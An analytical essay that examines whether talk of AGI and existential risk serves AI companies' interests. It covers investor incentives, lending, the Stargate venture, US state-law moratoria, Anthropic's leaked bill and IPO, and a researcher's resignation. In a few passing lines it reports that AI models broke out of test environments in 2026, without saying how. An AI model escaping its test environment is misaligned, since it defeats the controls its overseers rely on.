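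Emilio Barkett of Columbia University looks for the same kind of power in the wording of company essays. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is ten times longer. An "imaginary", in this sense, is a shared picture of a desirable future that also settles who should be in charge of getting there. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

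- The writer distances himself from prophets and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, not as the result of decisions. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and sums up decades of competing research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
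- The writer admits risks without letting them change his conclusion. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- The company seems indispensable although the essay hardly mentions it. Neither writer discusses revenue or competitors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the firm.

Barkett's reading describes Altman's essay well. It fits Amodei's less well, because Amodei writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, and that people will have to fight for them. Barkett replies that Amodei's closing vision of a permanent democratic victory cancels this doubt. But an executive can hardly pass under this reading, since he is a booster if he ignores the risks and is making the third move on the list if he admits them. Barkett does propose a fair test, whether the admission narrows the claims that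 follow it, and acknowledges that two essays can't show whether readers believed them.

AI executives' statements about stopping AI have varied. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By September he was one of three AI executives calling for a slowdown. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since AI models had broken out of test environments that summer. But if executives can decide to slow AI development, it was never inevitable.

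O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority, a requirement that developers show a system is safe before releasing it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. Some people who fear extinction from AGI also want the last two, though he describes their story as a way of putting democracy aside.

### What investors are buying

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, thinks AGI is so attractive to investors because it is vague. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them now, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the excitement going, including what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come and how it will make money. Unlike an inventor who promises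 a better insulin and eventually has to produce some, someone who promises AGI can redefine it, postpone it or announce that it has arrived.

Simple arithmetic shows why venture capitalists, who invest in young companies and expect most of them to fail, might like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital-software company has a 50 percent chance of returning four times an investment, and an AGI company has a 1 percent chance of returning a thousand times:

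0.50 × 4 = 2

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

On average the AGI company returns five times as much, although it will almost certainly lose the money. An investor can therefore back AGI while being 99 percent sure that it will fail, so investment in AGI is poor evidence that investors expect it. The founder can double the value of the bet to the investor by persuading them that the prize is twice as large, and a prize nobody can define has no obvious upper limit.

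Belsunces Gonçalves is less persuasive about politics. He treats calls for regulation and calls against it as two ways for technology leaders to keep control, so no position they took could count against his theory. He also gets an important sequence wrong, placing the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. The letter appeared in March, nearly two months before the testimony.

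His main example of deep hype leading to physical infrastructure is Stargate, a data-centre venture that Trump announced at the White House on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised an investment of $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Altman called it the "most important project of this era" (Goldman, 2025). According to Just Security, he told the audience that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and wasn't even the goal, because superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never imagined they could solve. He called it the start of a golden age.

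Son's speech is almost a caricature of what the critics describe, but the written announcement is more ordinary. It mentions American leadership, hundreds of thousands of jobs, factories and national security before AGI, which it says will benefit "all of humanity". Politicians have justified railways, dams and motorways on similar grounds. The AGI story probably did more to persuade Son than Trump, who talked mostly about jobs and the size of the buildings.

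Lenders now have to believe the story too. Reuters reported in November 2026 (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

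Lenders can't justify funding AI as venture capitalists do, by pointing to a small chance of an enormous return. A bondholder gets back at most the loan plus interest, however capable the AI becomes, so a 1 percent chance of spectacular success is worth almost nothing to them. Lenders may be trusting the profits that cloud companies already make from advertising, software and online shops. The Bank's warning matters most if they have started to treat profits from AI as equally reliable.

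O'Sullivan describes an arrangement in which investors keep the gains if AI succeeds and the public bears the costs if it fails. His view gained some support in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Even without a guarantee, people could lose money through their pension funds, or pay higher electricity bills for power lines built for data centres that turn out not to be needed.

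### Eric Schmidt's bet on the climate

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offers the clearest example of putting AGI ahead of another goal. According to the AI Now Institute, he argues that people aren't organised to solve climate change together and that AGI has the best chance of solving it, so we should build data centres as fast as possible, despite their emissions.

The institute replies that this treats the climate as a technical puzzle, when the difficult parts are political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. This is only partly right, because technology can make the politics easier, as solar panels did when they became cheap enough for governments to support without much sacrifice. But AGI wouldn't build power lines or close coal plants by itself, and the people who now fail to cooperate would still have to agree to those changes.

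Schmidt may also be right that AI will do the climate more good than harm, though not for his reason. In *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that existing uses of AI, such as running power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions from energy by about 5 percent in 2035 if people adopted them widely, considerably more than it expected data centres to emit. The agency added that such adoption was not guaranteed. None of these uses requires AGI, and the obstacle is again getting people to act.

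The last step of Schmidt's argument is the weakest, because it works only if any condition on AI amounts to giving it up. Even if AGI were the world's best hope, a government could require data centres to run on clean electricity. That might make them slower or more expensive to build, but it wouldn't end the research.

### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no general AI law to replace them. If the AGI story gives governments a reason to delay regulation, it could have had its greatest effect here.

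The Republican senator Ted Cruz tried to save the clause by making it a condition of some broadband funding, and negotiations over a five-year version collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and help China win the race for AI. Belief in very powerful AI was at least as useful to opponents, since someone who expects AI to stay much as it is has less reason to worry about freezing the law. In *The New York Times* that June, Amodei argued against the moratorium, saying that AI was changing much too fast for lawmakers to freeze the law for a decade. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, similarly said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

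The companies also disagreed with each other. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI developers from state laws. Anthropic preferred a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test for danger.

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order was much weaker than the moratorium, because a president can't repeal a state law by decree, but it might still make the governor of a poor state hesitate to sign an AI bill.

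### Demands that AI companies don't want

Some people who fear superintelligence propose laws to restrict AI, which would be hard to explain if that fear only helped AI companies. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, the libertarian magazine thinks the bill would reach much further than its name implies. Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

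Congress hasn't passed either proposal, but OpenAI is unlikely to welcome a pause, since it began training a model considerably more powerful than Astra on 28 August (Fortune, 2026). Executives call for a different kind of slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Each company would lose far less from a pace that it helps to set, and that also binds its rivals, than from a ban.

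Anthropic's position is the hardest to classify because the company says AI could be catastrophic and supports some regulation, but also builds some of the most capable models in the world. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill Congress already had. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

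This is close to what O'Sullivan would predict. A company that had warned about the danger drafted the rules, and the draft was lenient toward companies. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted a bill that a divided Congress might pass. Under either reading, the strongest public criticism came from people who take the danger at least as seriously as Anthropic does. Anthropic's warnings had helped create an audience that expected more from the company.

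A month later many of them publicly broke with the company. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) described a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and objected that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and the center counted more than a thousand by 24 November in its newsletter, *AISN #86*. The accelerationists presumably didn't sign out of fear of extinction, so the number doesn't measure how many people share that fear.

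Anthropic went public on 19 November, while more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. That argument requires Anthropic to keep building the powerful models that its critics want it to stop building.

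So the political critique is wrong if it means that fear of superintelligence always protects the industry. Defenders of the critique can reply that we should judge power by results, that nobody has banned anything, and that the most effective resistance so far has come from people with more ordinary worries, such as electricity bills. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a count of at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one Republican and one Democrat, both welcomed data centres and then moved to pause or restrict them.

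### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people saw his posts.

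Coxon had reason to expect people to call his warning marketing. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and some people, including LinkedIn users, found the timing too convenient. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

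This would have been a strange stunt. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that banks preparing to sell a company's shares don't want its researchers to announce that it has no plan for its most serious danger. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. In November he spoke to the protesters outside the company's headquarters.

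The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon means what he says. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points out that giving them up protects him from the charge that he stood to make millions when Anthropic went public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if his warning made AI look more powerful, or become worthless if it led to a ban. But accusing OpenAI of recklessness is a poor way to raise their price.

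Coxon's sincerity doesn't make him right. Forlini complains that he produced no documents and named no project that anyone could stop. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried that competition would force it to cut corners later. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim more credible either. Lichtenberg suggests that its size may be partly due to an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true.

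Anthropic's official reply showed how a company can benefit from a warning it didn't plan. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had "always been transparent" that AI would bring huge benefits and unprecedented risks, and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. It could hardly deny the danger after describing it for five years, so it agreed that AI was dangerous and presented itself as the careful developer, as it does to customers.

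### Belief and interest

A story can serve a company's interests even if nobody tells it for that reason. If ten of a hundred engineers think AGI is near, those ten are the most likely to apply to an AGI company, accept shares as part of their pay and work through the weekend. Investors prefer founders who sound certain, and people who are certain do that best. After a few years the company is full of believers who mean what they say in public. Barkett similarly finds no bad faith in Amodei's essay, and thinks that anyone in Amodei's position would feel pressure to write something like it.

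Interests can also affect what people conclude from a sincere belief. People who believe AI might kill everyone could decide to stop building it, or to build it first because somebody less careful will otherwise. The second choice lets a researcher keep a well-paid and fascinating job, so we should expect it to be more popular inside AI companies than outside them, even if everyone reasons honestly. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

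Whether people believe what they say is a separate question from whether saying it helps them. Sacrifices are some evidence of belief. Coxon gave up his shares, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A company makes a comparable sacrifice when it delays a product or stops work that its rivals continue. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a modest example in the summer of 2026, when both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause is evidence against such belief, though a company might sincerely decide that stopping alone would only let others take the lead.

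In the prospectus it had to give potential shareholders, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". State of AI had expected the company's lawyers to turn the danger into dry language about regulation and reputation. The warning is less useful as evidence than it looks, because companies tend to list every danger they can think of in case shareholders sue over one they left out. Investors bought the shares anyway, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. They may have taken the warning as a sign of a powerful product, or not taken it seriously.

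Private messages are better evidence. In a May 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't avoid developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so he evidently didn't invent the argument later for the public. But even in this email, he was writing to a possible investor whose help he wanted.

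Researchers could test for salesmanship more systematically by collecting dated warnings from executives and from academics who own no shares in AI companies. If executives' warnings became more frequent before they raised money and academics' didn't, that would suggest salesmanship. If both groups spoke up after incidents such as the escapes of 2026, the warnings would look more like responses to events. To find out whether the warnings help companies, researchers would have to track share prices, investment and proposed laws afterwards. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that predicted dates for AGI often follow "funding cycles", but he doesn't compare the two sets of dates, which would be a fairly easy place to start.
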